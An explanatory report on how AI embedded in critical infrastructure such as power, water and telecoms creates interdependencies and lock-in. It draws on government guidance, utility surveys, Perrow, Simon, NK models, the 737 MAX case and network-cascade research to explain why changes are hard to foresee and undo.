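# AI in Critical Infrastructure: Unforeseen Consequences of Interlinked Systems and the Limits of Government Control

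## What does it mean for AI to be embedded in critical infrastructure?

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or national security, including electricity, water, transport, telecoms, finance and hospitals. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City with electricity, already uses artificial intelligence (AI) in customer service, in inspecting and mapping its network, and in finding equipment that may soon cause problems, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting. Other utilities in the state use models to predict outages and electricity use, and the New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data for managing vegetation.

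None of the uses in that list involves software opening a circuit breaker by itself, but they affect more than office work. If repair crews follow a model's recommendations, its output helps determine which transformer they service this month and which one waits. AI is embedded, as the term is used here, once an operator's staff, data and equipment have come to rely on it.

Suppose a utility installs a model to rank its transformers by risk of failure, then cuts back on routine inspections. The direct effect is fewer wasted trips. A second-order consequence arises from how other systems or people respond to a change, rather than from the change itself. Here, inspectors might get out of practice at judging transformers themselves. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, list this kind of skill loss among the risks in guidance they published in December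 2025 with seven partner agencies. After a few years, the utility has also bought sensors to feed the model, signed a long contract with the vendor and let some inspectors go. This is lock-in, the state in which investment, habits and dependent systems make a technology much harder to leave than to keep. If a regulator now wants a record of what the model recommended, or a way to overrule it, the utility faces a retrofit, which means adding a safeguard or means of oversight to a system already in use.

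### Where AI sits, from the pump to the office

A utility's email and billing run on ordinary information technology. Its pumps, breakers and valves run on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. Engineers commonly picture the two as one stack of levels, the Purdue model, with the physical process at the bottom and the business at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC use that stack to sort the ways operators use AI, or could use it:

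- Level 0 holds the field devices, meaning the sensors and the motors that move things. AI mostly gets its raw material here, since the readings can train predictive models and show when something has drifted from normal.
- Level 1 holds local controllers, the small rugged computers that regulate a single process. Some recent ones run lightweight models, trained beforehand, that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state.
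- Level 2 is supervision of one process or production line, including the screens that operators watch. Predictive models go through the data for early signs of a fault and alert the operator.
- Level 3 covers the whole site. Its databases, which engineers call historians, store the accumulated readings, and models use them to predict which machines need maintenance or to recommend a course of action.
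- Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Language models and AI agents (software that takes actions as well as producing text) mostly belong here, where they speed up office work, analyse data exported from the plant and look for intruders.

At levels 0 to 3, operators mostly use predictive models, and at levels 4 and 5 they mostly use language models. This split makes sense because a predictive model returns something narrow, such as the chance that a bearing will fail, while a language model is less predictable. Engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers, and some of those answers will be plausible but false. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that operators almost certainly should not let language models make safety decisions for operational technology.

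The levels of the stack are less cleanly separated in a plant than on paper. Some vendors now build AI into devices, and some of those devices need an internet connection to function, which ties a machine near the bottom of the stack to a computer outside the utility. A recommendation from level 4 can also travel down as a work order. For devices that need a connection, the agencies' voluntary guidance is to push data out of the plant to wherever the AI runs, without giving the AI a standing connection back in, and to ask vendors whether their product can work on the premises.

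### Advising, acting within limits and acting alone

The level shows where a piece of AI sits, but not how much authority it has, which probably matters more for safety.

Some AI systems only advise human operators. CISA and ASD's ACSC give a fictional example of a system that uses a generator's sensor history and maintenance records to warn of a failure 30 days ahead. A person then decides whether to take the generator out of service. Errors in such a system still do harm, but slowly. The utility can replace a good part too early, or false alarms can tire operators until they stop paying attention.

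Other AI acts within limits, such as a level 1 controller that balances loads inside fixed bounds, with conventional automation or a person taking over when its outputs leave those bounds. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of optimisation software that degrades gracefully in bad conditions while alerting human supervisors.

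AI that acts alone does not need a person to approve each step. Examples in the same NIST note include autonomous robots, autonomous vehicles, and agents that respond to cyberattacks. Even for these, Sheh and Stanley want tested guardrails or a simple fail-safe controller underneath. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to restrict AI's active control when no human is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone on shift notices it.

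Whether an AI system advises or acts depends on its operators as much as on its software. An operator who accepts every recommendation has in effect handed over the decision, even though the software hasn't changed. The agencies have a similar worry about over-reliance, that an operator who has stopped checking other sources will miss whatever the AI misses.

### How widely operators use it

Nobody has a good count of the AI uses in critical infrastructure. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered companies to report their AI uses, which suggests it did not already have a full list. A few weeks later, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's Consumer Counsel petitioned their own regulator to review utilities' use of AI. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), Tong said that his office knows the utilities use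 AI but that the extent and scope of that use are not public.

Europe does have official statistics on how many companies use AI. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, the share rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025. Information and communication firms lead with more than 60%, but that category mixes telecoms providers with software developers and digital platforms, so the figure is a poor guide to who runs AI on a phone network. The share is also relatively high among electricity and other utilities. The statistics count any company that uses at least one AI technology, so a power company that drafts letters with a chatbot would count the same as one that balances load with a neural network.

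Water has more surveys than most sectors, and they don't measure the same thing:

- For *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023), researchers took a random sample of 49 large American water utilities and found that 12 of them, or 24%, had used some form of AI. The uses were experimental, manual or partial. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15% and 38%.
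- The American Water Works Association (AWWA) surveyed the industry in late 2025. AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) gives 56% who expect some benefit from generative AI and 49% who say they have no policy governing AI use. The AWWA sample was large, at 2,171 people, but they volunteered, and these two questions concern expectations and policy. Smart Cities Dive (2026) adds that respondents want robust safeguards before generative AI spreads widely.
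- WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a trade white paper, draws on 100 professionals and calls AI adoption "almost nonexistent".
- Xylem (2026), which sells technology to water utilities, cites a count by Bluefield Research of 107 AI initiatives led by utilities worldwide in 2025. An initiative may be no more than a pilot.

Together, these sources are consistent with a sector that has many trials but few systems in continuous operation. They aren't enough to estimate a percentage for 2026, and none of them separates AI that advises from AI that controls.

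The most careful attempt at a cross-sector inventory of AI uses is now two years old. For *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed US government reports and the research literature on energy, finance and water. Some of the uses they found were not new, since firms have scanned security logs with AI since the 1990s. They found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology, which they attributed partly to operators' fear of causing errors in critical equipment. They often couldn't tell whether a use was live, planned or merely feasible, or what type of AI it involved. The finding about generative AI may well be out of date, but the gap in the evidence remains, and in April 2026 Sheh and Stanley were still asking operators to send in their current uses. None of the percentages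 above covers hospitals or banks.

### Dependence runs both ways

One system depends on another when its state relies on the other's, and two systems are interdependent when each needs the other to work. *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) makes the same distinction. The standard classification, which has four kinds of interdependency, comes from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). The paper cites the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite to show that the subject is more than theoretical. A Penn State World Campus course page reprints the four kinds with examples.

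Physical interdependence means that each system needs a material output of the other. For example, a railway brings coal to a power station, which supplies the electricity the railway needs to run. Cyber interdependence means that a system's state depends on information carried by another, as when a grid's control room relies on a data link. Geographic interdependence means that one local event can affect both systems because they are close together, even if they exchange nothing. A fire under a bridge, for instance, can cut both a power line and a fibre-optic cable that hang there. Logical interdependence covers all other links, which often run through human decisions, as when cheap petrol in summer increases motorway traffic. Two systems can be interdependent in several of these ways at once.

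Effects also spread beyond the first connected system. LibreTexts' *Infrastructure Interdependencies* traces the effects of a power failure from the water supply to farming and eventually banking. AI is becoming a tool for tracing these effects. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US Department of Energy officials say they use it to model how critical systems depend on one another.

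AI adds cyber links wherever an operator installs it, and it also adds a heavy physical dependence on the power grid, because its computers need electricity. For example, Business Standard's *New York faces looming power shortage as data centre demand surges* reports that the state's grid operator has projected a statewide shortfall for the first time, of about 225 megawatts in 2033 and more than 1,850 megawatts in 2036. New York City, which Con Edison serves, could run short as soon as 2032. Large customers, led by data centres and factories, are expected to add 2,700 megawatts of demand. AI is only part of the cause, since the forecast also reflects the growing risk that the state's ageing fossil-fuel plants will break down.

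Data centres also need water for cooling, and AWWA's report *Cooling the Cloud* covers their effects on water utilities. If a power utility runs its outage model in a distant data centre, it needs the telecoms network to reach the model, and the network needs the utility's power. A long blackout could therefore cut off the model when control room operators most need it.

### Complexity and coupling

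Some interdependent systems are more dangerous to alter than others. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow sorts systems along two axes, which he developed after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

His first axis is how complex the interactions between parts are. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, the effects of a failure in the middle are easy to follow. In a complex system, the parts sit close together, share components and feed back on each other, and operators infer the system's state from indirect signs. The second axis is how tightly the parts are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, there is so little slack or delay that a disturbance in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, reorder the steps or find a substitute.

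Complexity and coupling are independent. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow expects systems that are both complex and tightly coupled to have what he calls normal accidents, in which small failures combine in a way that no designer anticipated, then spread faster than operators can understand them. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three had happened before, and staff could have handled any of them separately.

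A post office is linear, and it is loosely coupled because letters can wait a day and another office can sort them. A power grid is tightly coupled, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment and a fault can reach a neighbouring region before anyone responds. Its complexity seems more debatable. Engineers understand the physics well, but a grid has many interacting controls and feedback loops, which Perrow lists among the traits of complex systems.

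Perrow does not classify water plants. The Walkerton Inquiry, which Ontario set up after contaminated drinking water caused a deadly outbreak in 2000, describes treatment as a series of barriers: filtration, then perhaps chlorination, then enough leftover chlorine in the pipes to protect people if an earlier step fails. This arrangement is mostly linear. Storage tanks give a water plant more slack than a power grid has, but it has less than a post office because nobody can recall contaminated water once it reaches the taps.

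AI can change both how complex a system is and how tightly its parts are coupled. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that adding AI usually makes the whole system more complex, and they warn that tighter coupling of actions raises the risk of a cascade, a sequence of failures in which each one causes the next. For example, a water plant that lets a model set the chlorine dose from live sensor data adds a feedback loop. Perrow notes, however, that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once technology allowed separation rules and narrow routes. AI that warns operators earlier could similarly loosen coupling by giving them more time to respond.

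He also describes a dilemma that bears on how much authority to give AI. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, but complexity requires discretion for the people closest to the equipment, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. AI that acts alone can make the fast decisions, but it is much less clear whether it leaves those people able to use their discretion.

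The theory explains fewer accidents than its fame suggests. Perrow himself says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* were not normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. Ordinary component failures are far more common than normal accidents. The axes help identify where changes to a system are likely to cause surprises, but they are a poor guide to the total number of accidents.

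Regulators in New York and Connecticut are asking what AI systems utilities have already installed. This is an example of David Collingridge's dilemma of control, in which a technology is easy to change before people know its effects but hard to change by the time they do.

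## Why is it hard to change one part of an interlinked system?

A widely used technology is hard to change partly because other things depend on it. When engineers replace one part, they may have to adjust the parts connected to it, and then the parts connected to those. How far these adjustments spread varies a great deal between systems, and depends in large part on how strongly the parts are linked and in what pattern.

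### Near-decomposability

The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave the standard account in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those within each part.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, while thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, then after several hours all the cubicles in any one room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

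Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. In a square table of these rates, with the cubicles grouped by room, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and every number outside the blocks is below some small bound, ε. Simon concludes that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building over that longer period.

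Simon was describing how parts behave and says little there about people changing them, but the idea extends easily to such changes. A heater in one cubicle warms its own room within hours and barely affects the next room that day, so an engineer can work on that room separately. In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (2002), Simon similarly argued that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster under natural selection than others do.

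Suppose a safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average to open it. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever one dial is right, the thief needs about 500, because they can set each dial and then leave it alone.

Simon's long-run conclusion suggests that a week-long trial can miss harm caused by a change. For example, if transformer inspectors lose their skill because a model does the ranking, the harm will show up years later, through a link that acts too slowly for the trial to detect.

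Infrastructure is only partly like the building. In his account of the economy, Simon made an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most industries, and electricity is similarly linked to other infrastructures. He also remarked that telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances, so engineers can't find the thick walls just by looking at a map. *Simon on complexity* (2013), an essay on his later work, raises the further problem that causes can be non-linear. A protective relay does nothing until the current passes a limit, and then it disconnects the line, so the link looks weak when measured on an ordinary day. Mathematical models of cascades are meant to capture this kind of threshold.

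### Counting the dead ends

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, and his collaborators devised the NK model in the 1980s to study how genes interact. Researchers now also use it in management science and economics (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017, *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*). They can use it to count how often improving a system one part at a time stops short of the best arrangement.

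A system in the model has N parts, each with two possible settings. Each part contributes a random number to the system's performance that depends on its own setting and the settings of K other parts. Overall performance is the average of these contributions. Someone improves the system by flipping one part's setting at a time, keeping the flip if performance rises, and stopping when no single flip helps.

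If K is 0, no part affects any other. Each part has a better setting regardless of how the rest are set, as in the safe that clicks, so changing one part at a time and keeping each improvement always leads to the best design.

If K is N − 1, every part affects every other. Changing one part then redraws all the contributions, so a design's performance is unrelated to that of its N neighbours, the designs that differ from it in one part. The search stops at a design only if it outperforms all N neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). With 2^N possible designs, the expected number of stopping points is 2^N/(N + 1), a formula that *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) credits to earlier work by Kauffman and others. For N = 10 this is 1,024/11, or about 93. One of these is the best design. At each of the other 92 or so, any one change makes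 performance worse, even though some combination of changes would improve it. For N = 20 there are nearly 50,000 stopping points.

Few real systems are that interlinked. Hwang and colleagues report that even in biology, the fully random version predicts more peaks than are measured. In *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007) collected published maps of product designs with 13 to 111 elements. On average, each element depended on only 1.4 to 6.8 others.

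They also found that the arrangement of links matters, not just the number. They simulated systems of 12 decisions, held the total number of links fixed at the equivalent of K = 2, and rearranged them. In a centralised pattern, where a few decisions affect everything else, there were 3.4 stopping points on average, and 56.4% of searches found the best design. In what they call a dependent pattern, where a few decisions depend on everything else, there were 129 stopping points, and only 3.3% of searches succeeded. Centralised systems are easier to improve because once someone has settled the few influential decisions, the rest can be improved one at a time. In a dependent system, a change anywhere disturbs the few decisions that depend on everything else. Real patterns can also have more stopping points than random ones. A car's brake system had 61.2, against 53.0 for a random pattern with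 slightly more links.

By analogy, an AI model that takes in readings from all over a plant seems more like one of the few sensitive parts. The analogy is loose, because the model behind it leaves out most of what makes infrastructure expensive to change.

In the model, changes are free, so replacing a central part costs no more than replacing a trivial one. Its search cannot anticipate conflicts between parts, whereas engineers can foresee some of them and change two parts together. The model also leaves out customers who need the service during the work.

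Simon's parable of two watchmakers is closer to that last problem. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts and have to stop whenever the phone rings. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so he loses little work when interrupted, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart each time. Simon calculates that if the chance of interruption is 1% per part, the second man takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. A utility that alters a running system is in a similar position, because each stage of the work has to leave something that functions if the money or time runs out.

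### What engineering records show

Westland Helicopters, a British manufacturer, partly redesigned its EH101 for each new customer. *Change prediction for an EH101 helicopter*, a University of Cambridge case description, explains that balance and vibration link the aircraft's systems closely, and that designers also have to keep weight down. In *Predicting change propagation in complex design* (2001), Clarkson, Simons and Eckert used the company as a case study for a method for predicting where a change will spread.

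The method starts with a table of which parts depend on which. For each link, engineers estimate how likely a change in one part is to force a change in the other, and how much redesign that would involve. The method also includes indirect routes. Suppose a change to part A has a 20% chance of directly forcing a change in C, and a 50% chance of forcing one in B, which then has a 40% chance of forcing one in C. The indirect route also has a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) of changing C. If the two routes are independent, the chance that C has to change is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36%, nearly double the chance from the direct link alone.

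*Multilayer Network Modeling of Change Propagation for Engineering Change Management* (Pasqual, 2010) reports on a study of Westland, which found that a single change could cost up to $80,000. The company's chief engineers estimated that as many as half of all changes surprised the people involved.

The largest body of evidence is more reassuring. *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems* (Giffin et al.) examined 41,500 change requests from the eight-year development of a sensor system with 46 subsystem areas. Engineers implemented about half of them. Pasqual later studied the same programme and found that about 91% of initial changes (33,152 of 36,184) led to no others, and that no chain of changes ran longer than five generations.

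That is far from a system in which everything depends on everything. Most of the changes were small, though, and the records show only the links that somebody logged. About 3,000 initial changes did spread, and 22% of the steps went between areas with no direct interface, which the Westland method assumes can't happen. A lead engineer explained that people under deadline pressure sometimes bypassed the intended structure, for example by adding entries to a shared settings file. The official map of a system can therefore omit links through which changes spread.

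Giffin and colleagues also found that change activity peaked late, because joining and testing the subsystems revealed work that engineers had to redo. *A socio-technical systems analysis of change processes*, a thesis comparing two NASA missions, found that the Mars Science Laboratory had an "avalanche" of changes before NASA reset its launch date, while a simpler Earth-observing satellite did not. NASA officially blamed the delay on technical difficulties, and the thesis suggests only that snowballing changes may have contributed.

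Most changes to one part of a system stop, but some spread to other parts. *Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products*, based on cases in an aerospace and an automotive company, identifies thin margins between coupled parts as one cause. A part with spare capacity absorbs a change, but each change uses up some of that capacity, and eventually the part starts passing changes on. Similarly, a transformer on the grid can take a new data centre only if it has enough spare capacity.

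### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 in the 1960s to sit low on the ground, which left little space under its wings. In 2011, under pressure from a more efficient Airbus, the company decided to fit larger engines, which engineers had to mount higher and further forward. In that position, the engine housings added lift when the nose was already high, which tended to push it higher still. Boeing dealt with this by adding software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

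As first designed, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and only when two different kinds of measurement indicated it was needed. Test flights then showed a handling problem at low speed. Boeing extended the software to cover it and let MCAS move the tail about four times as far. It also dropped one of the two measurements, so a single faulty sensor could now activate MCAS.

The changes to the 737 MAX also affected pilot training. Boeing wanted airlines to move their existing 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines about $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. Boeing left MCAS, the flight-control software, out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed after bad readings from a single sensor on each plane repeatedly triggered the software. The crashes killed 346 people. The US House transportation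 committee traced most of this history in its 2020 report.

Boeing treated the old airframe and the old training as fixed, so the software had to compensate for whatever the new engines changed. A team looking only at physical parts would have missed the last two links in the chain. But the case is weak evidence that such changes are impossible, because Boeing could have taken the measures at the start that the Federal Aviation Administration later required. When the agency lifted its grounding of the MAX after 20 months, it required MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once per event, and it required simulator training for pilots.

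### Entanglement in machine learning

Machine learning has a version of this problem that D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called entanglement in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They summed it up as "changing anything changes everything".

Suppose a model predicts water demand partly from two temperature sensors that usually agree. Training divides the weight between them. If a technician replaces one with a noisier sensor and retrains the model, more of the weight moves to the other. A fault in that other sensor then distorts the prediction more than before, even though nobody has changed the sensor itself.

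Models also build on one another. A utility might train a second model to correct the first one's errors in a particular district. If engineers later improve the first model, the second keeps correcting errors that no longer occur, and the district's forecasts may get worse. Kauffman's model counts dead ends like this one, where the utility has to change both models to gain from improving either. Sculley and colleagues also warned about undeclared consumers, which are teams that use a model's output without telling its owner. The owner can't warn these teams before changing the model.

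When a language model is the central part of an interlinked system, its supplier can change that part from outside. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of its answers to coding problems that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version put formatting marks around the code. The marks would hardly matter to a person, but a program designed to run bare code would have failed. Those versions are now obsolete, but suppliers still eventually retire old models, so any operator who has tuned instructions, checks and connected software to one version faces the same difficulty.

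### Links through money and habit

Some of the links that hold a technology in place aren't technical. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled one of them in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and others B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, perhaps because spare parts and trained staff become easier to find.

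Suppose a buyer values technology A at a and technology B at b before counting other users, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds r to its value. A buyer who naturally prefers A, so that a is larger than b, will still choose B once r(n_B − n_A) exceeds a − b, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters. If a − b is 10 and r is 1, buyers who prefer A will choose B once it leads by more than 10 adopters. Everyone then chooses B, and its lead keeps growing. Chance decides which technology reaches such a lead first, so the winner need not be the better one.

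Economists disagree about how often this happens. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, argues that there is only poor evidence for the favourite example, in which the QWERTY keyboard beat a better rival. If a switch is worth much more than it costs, someone can usually profit by organising it. This argument seems weaker for a regulated utility, which may not be allowed to keep the profit.

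Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrification, used the term "technological momentum" to describe how large systems become harder to change. As a power system grows, it gathers companies, engineers trained in its methods, laws and sunk investment, which tend to keep it developing in the same direction. Society can shape a young system fairly easily, but the system has more influence on society as it matures. Hughes thought people could still redirect a mature system, though with more effort.

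### Must a technical system be taken whole?

Other writers have gone much further than Hughes. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that modern techniques form a single whole, so people can't keep the good parts and discard the bad. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He stressed that a technology works only if its surroundings meet its requirements. A car, for example, needs roads, fuel and traffic laws. He also described reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. Winner was less fatalistic than Ellul, and proposed deliberately dismantling or disconnecting some technologies to find out what depends on them.

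Theodore Kaczynski, whose mail bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995, held the most extreme version of this view. He argued in his manifesto that modern medicine, for example, depends on advances in chemistry, computing and other fields, which in turn depend on the whole industrial economy. He concluded that reform is futile and the system has to collapse. In *The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism*, the political theorist Sean Fleming finds that Kaczynski drew heavily on Ellul, as well as on the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman.

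The weak step in this argument is assuming that if we need a function, we also need the particular thing that now provides it. A hospital needs electricity, but not from any particular power station. Governments have also withdrawn some widespread technologies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a system must be kept or abandoned whole. Taken literally, the claim also seems inconsistent with the sensor programme, where 91% of the initial changes led to no others.

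Modular design is the main way engineers separate a part's function from the particular part that performs it. *Modularity, near-decomposability and interdependence* defines a modular system as one with separable parts and almost no interdependence between them, which is stricter than Simon's condition. A wall socket comes close to meeting this definition. Because the voltage, frequency and plug are standard, a household can replace its refrigerator and the power company can replace a generator without either telling the other.

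An interface can even help to retire the system behind it. New York's first central power station, which Thomas Edison opened in 1882, supplied direct current. Alternating current won the market, but some buildings still had lifts and other equipment that ran on direct current. Con Edison ended its direct-current service only in 2007, and the remaining customers could install converters on their premises instead of rebuilding their lifts.

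The strong thesis is partly right, because modularity has limits. One is cost. Westland could not make the EH101 fully modular at a reasonable price, according to *Change prediction for an EH101 helicopter*, because a helicopter's parts affect one another through weight and vibration wherever engineers draw the boundaries. Another is that the interface between modules becomes very hard to change. Eastern Japan has run its grid at 50 hertz and western Japan at 60 since the 1890s, when Tokyo and Osaka bought generators from different countries. After the 2011 earthquake shut down power stations in the east, converters between the two halves could carry only about 1.2 gigawatts, a small fraction of what the region had lost.

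AI in infrastructure is generally easier to change when its connection to other systems is narrow. If a model sends a controller one number, and the controller rejects anything outside fixed limits, an operator can swap the model and test the replacement against the same limits. An agent that reads from a dozen databases and issues work orders in plain language has no such boundary. An operator could build one, but would first have to find out which staff and software rely on the agent's output.

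## Why are the side effects hard to foresee?

An operator could identify every person and program that relies on an AI agent's output and still not know what a change to the agent would do. There are usually too many combinations to test. Some effects appear only once a disturbance passes a certain size, people change their behaviour in response, and systems that look separate can make the same mistake at the same time.

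### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose a city has 20 linked systems, such as its power grid, waterworks, hospitals and phone network. They form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If each pair or group takes a day to test, testing all the pairs takes about six months and testing all the groups of three takes another three years. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, and testing all 4,845 groups of four would take 13 years. Adding one more system, such as an AI model that all the others use, creates 20 new pairs and 190 new groups of three.

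Software testers can avoid much of this problem. A single test that sets the state of all 20 systems covers one combination of states for every pair, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every combination for every pair. Most faults also involve only a few parts. In a 2004 paper, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reported that single input values triggered 67% of the failures in a NASA database application, while pairs brought the total to 93% and groups of three to 98%.

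These methods work less well outside a test laboratory. A city can't cut off a hospital's power and phones together to see what happens, so engineers have to test most combinations in simulation, and a simulation includes only the links they know about. The official map of a system can leave out links, as the sensor programme described earlier showed.

### Thresholds

Small tests also mislead when a system absorbs minor disturbances and then suddenly fails. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple model of how this can happen in two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Links within each network are random, and in the version described here each node has four neighbours on average. Each power station is also paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. A node works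 only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

Some nodes then fail at random, and their partners fail with them. These losses cut other nodes off from the main body of their network, so those nodes and their partners fail too. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

A single network without partners is much sturdier. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failures. Each node reached by following links leads to about four more, of which about 4p still work. If 4p is less than 1, meaning that fewer than 25% of nodes survive, every chain of working nodes soon ends and the network has no main body. As p falls toward 25%, the main body shrinks smoothly to nothing.

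With two interdependent networks, the fraction P of nodes still working at the end satisfies P = p(1 − e^(−4P))². If p is below 2.4554/4, or about 61%, the only solution is zero. The equation for a single network is the same without the square. Solving both gives these results:

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working at the end, single network | Still working at the end, two interdependent networks |
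|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

Going from 38% to 39% barely affects the single network but destroys the interdependent pair. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, also describes how isolated networks fail gradually while interdependent ones fail abruptly.

The collapse is hard to recognise even while it is happening. In the model, if 39% of nodes fail at the start, the share still working falls to 54%, then 45%, 41% and 39% as failures pass back and forth between the networks. The cascade continues until nothing works, but an operator watching these stages might reasonably conclude that it was dying out because the losses were shrinking.

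Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues published the model in *Nature* in 2010, using the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003 as their real-world example. They described power-station shutdowns that disabled communication equipment, which caused more power stations to fail. The example gives the model only limited support, because the model doesn't include overloads. The blackout began when a power line in Switzerland flashed over to a tree and other lines carrying electricity towards Italy became overloaded.

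The model also assumes that every node fails when its partner fails. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in a later paper that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, failure becomes gradual again. This supports having a fallback, a tested way to keep a service running without the system that normally runs it. For example, a waterworks can keep running when its AI model is offline if staff can set the chlorine dose by hand.

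*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models overloads and reports a more encouraging result. In the model, grains of sand represent load and land on random nodes. A node that holds as many grains as it has neighbours topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too.

Researchers simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the share of nodes linked to the other network. As that share rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance of a cascade toppling more than half of a given network fell by about 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the load. Beyond that point the chance rose again, because extra links made it easier for load to come back and let the two networks hold more load in total, which fed larger cascades. The largest cascades across both networks combined grew somewhat as links were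 added, even when each network was becoming safer on its own.

Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on maps of two real power grids in the southeastern United States that are connected by eight lines. More connections again reduced the largest cascades within a grid. But the sand doesn't follow the physical laws that determine how current divides among power lines, so 7.5% isn't a target for engineers.

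The two models differ on whether the first few links make a network safer because they represent different kinds of link. In Brummitt and colleagues' model, a link lets one network take load off another, as a power line to a neighbouring region does. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a node can't work without its link, like a pump that needs a remote AI model to run. Unless an operator knows which kind of link it is adding, it can't even predict whether the risk will rise or fall.

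Operators may not be able to tell from minor faults whether a new connection makes the grid safer. In the sandpile model, links between networks make small cascades more common and large ones rarer, up to the 7.5% point. An operator who judged a new connection by a year of minor faults could therefore remove one that was protecting the grid from large cascades.

### People respond to the change

The nodes in these models follow fixed rules, but drivers, customers and staff can change what they do. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

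Suppose 4,000 drivers go from Start to End every morning, through either A or B. On the route through A, the narrow road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the wide road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the route through B, the wide road comes first and takes 45 minutes, and the narrow road from B to End takes T/100 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

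The city then opens a road from A to B that takes almost no time. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives after about 40 minutes, so others follow. Once everyone does this, each narrow road takes 4,000/100 = 40 minutes and the whole trip takes 80. A driver who alone went back to either old route would take 85 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch.

The road's effect depends on how many people drive. With 2,000 drivers, it cuts the trip from 55 minutes to 40, and it lengthens the trip only when there are more than 3,000. A trial in a quiet month would therefore show a large and real benefit, but the road would slow drivers down once traffic grew enough.

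Planners can put an upper limit on the harm even when they can't predict what drivers will do. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, as they do here, drivers who choose their own routes take at most a third longer on average than they would under the best possible routing.

Software that makes choices for individual customers could create a similar problem. If thousands of electric cars are all set to charge during the cheapest hour, they create a new peak in demand. Each charger does what its owner wants, and a test of one charger would show only that it saves money.

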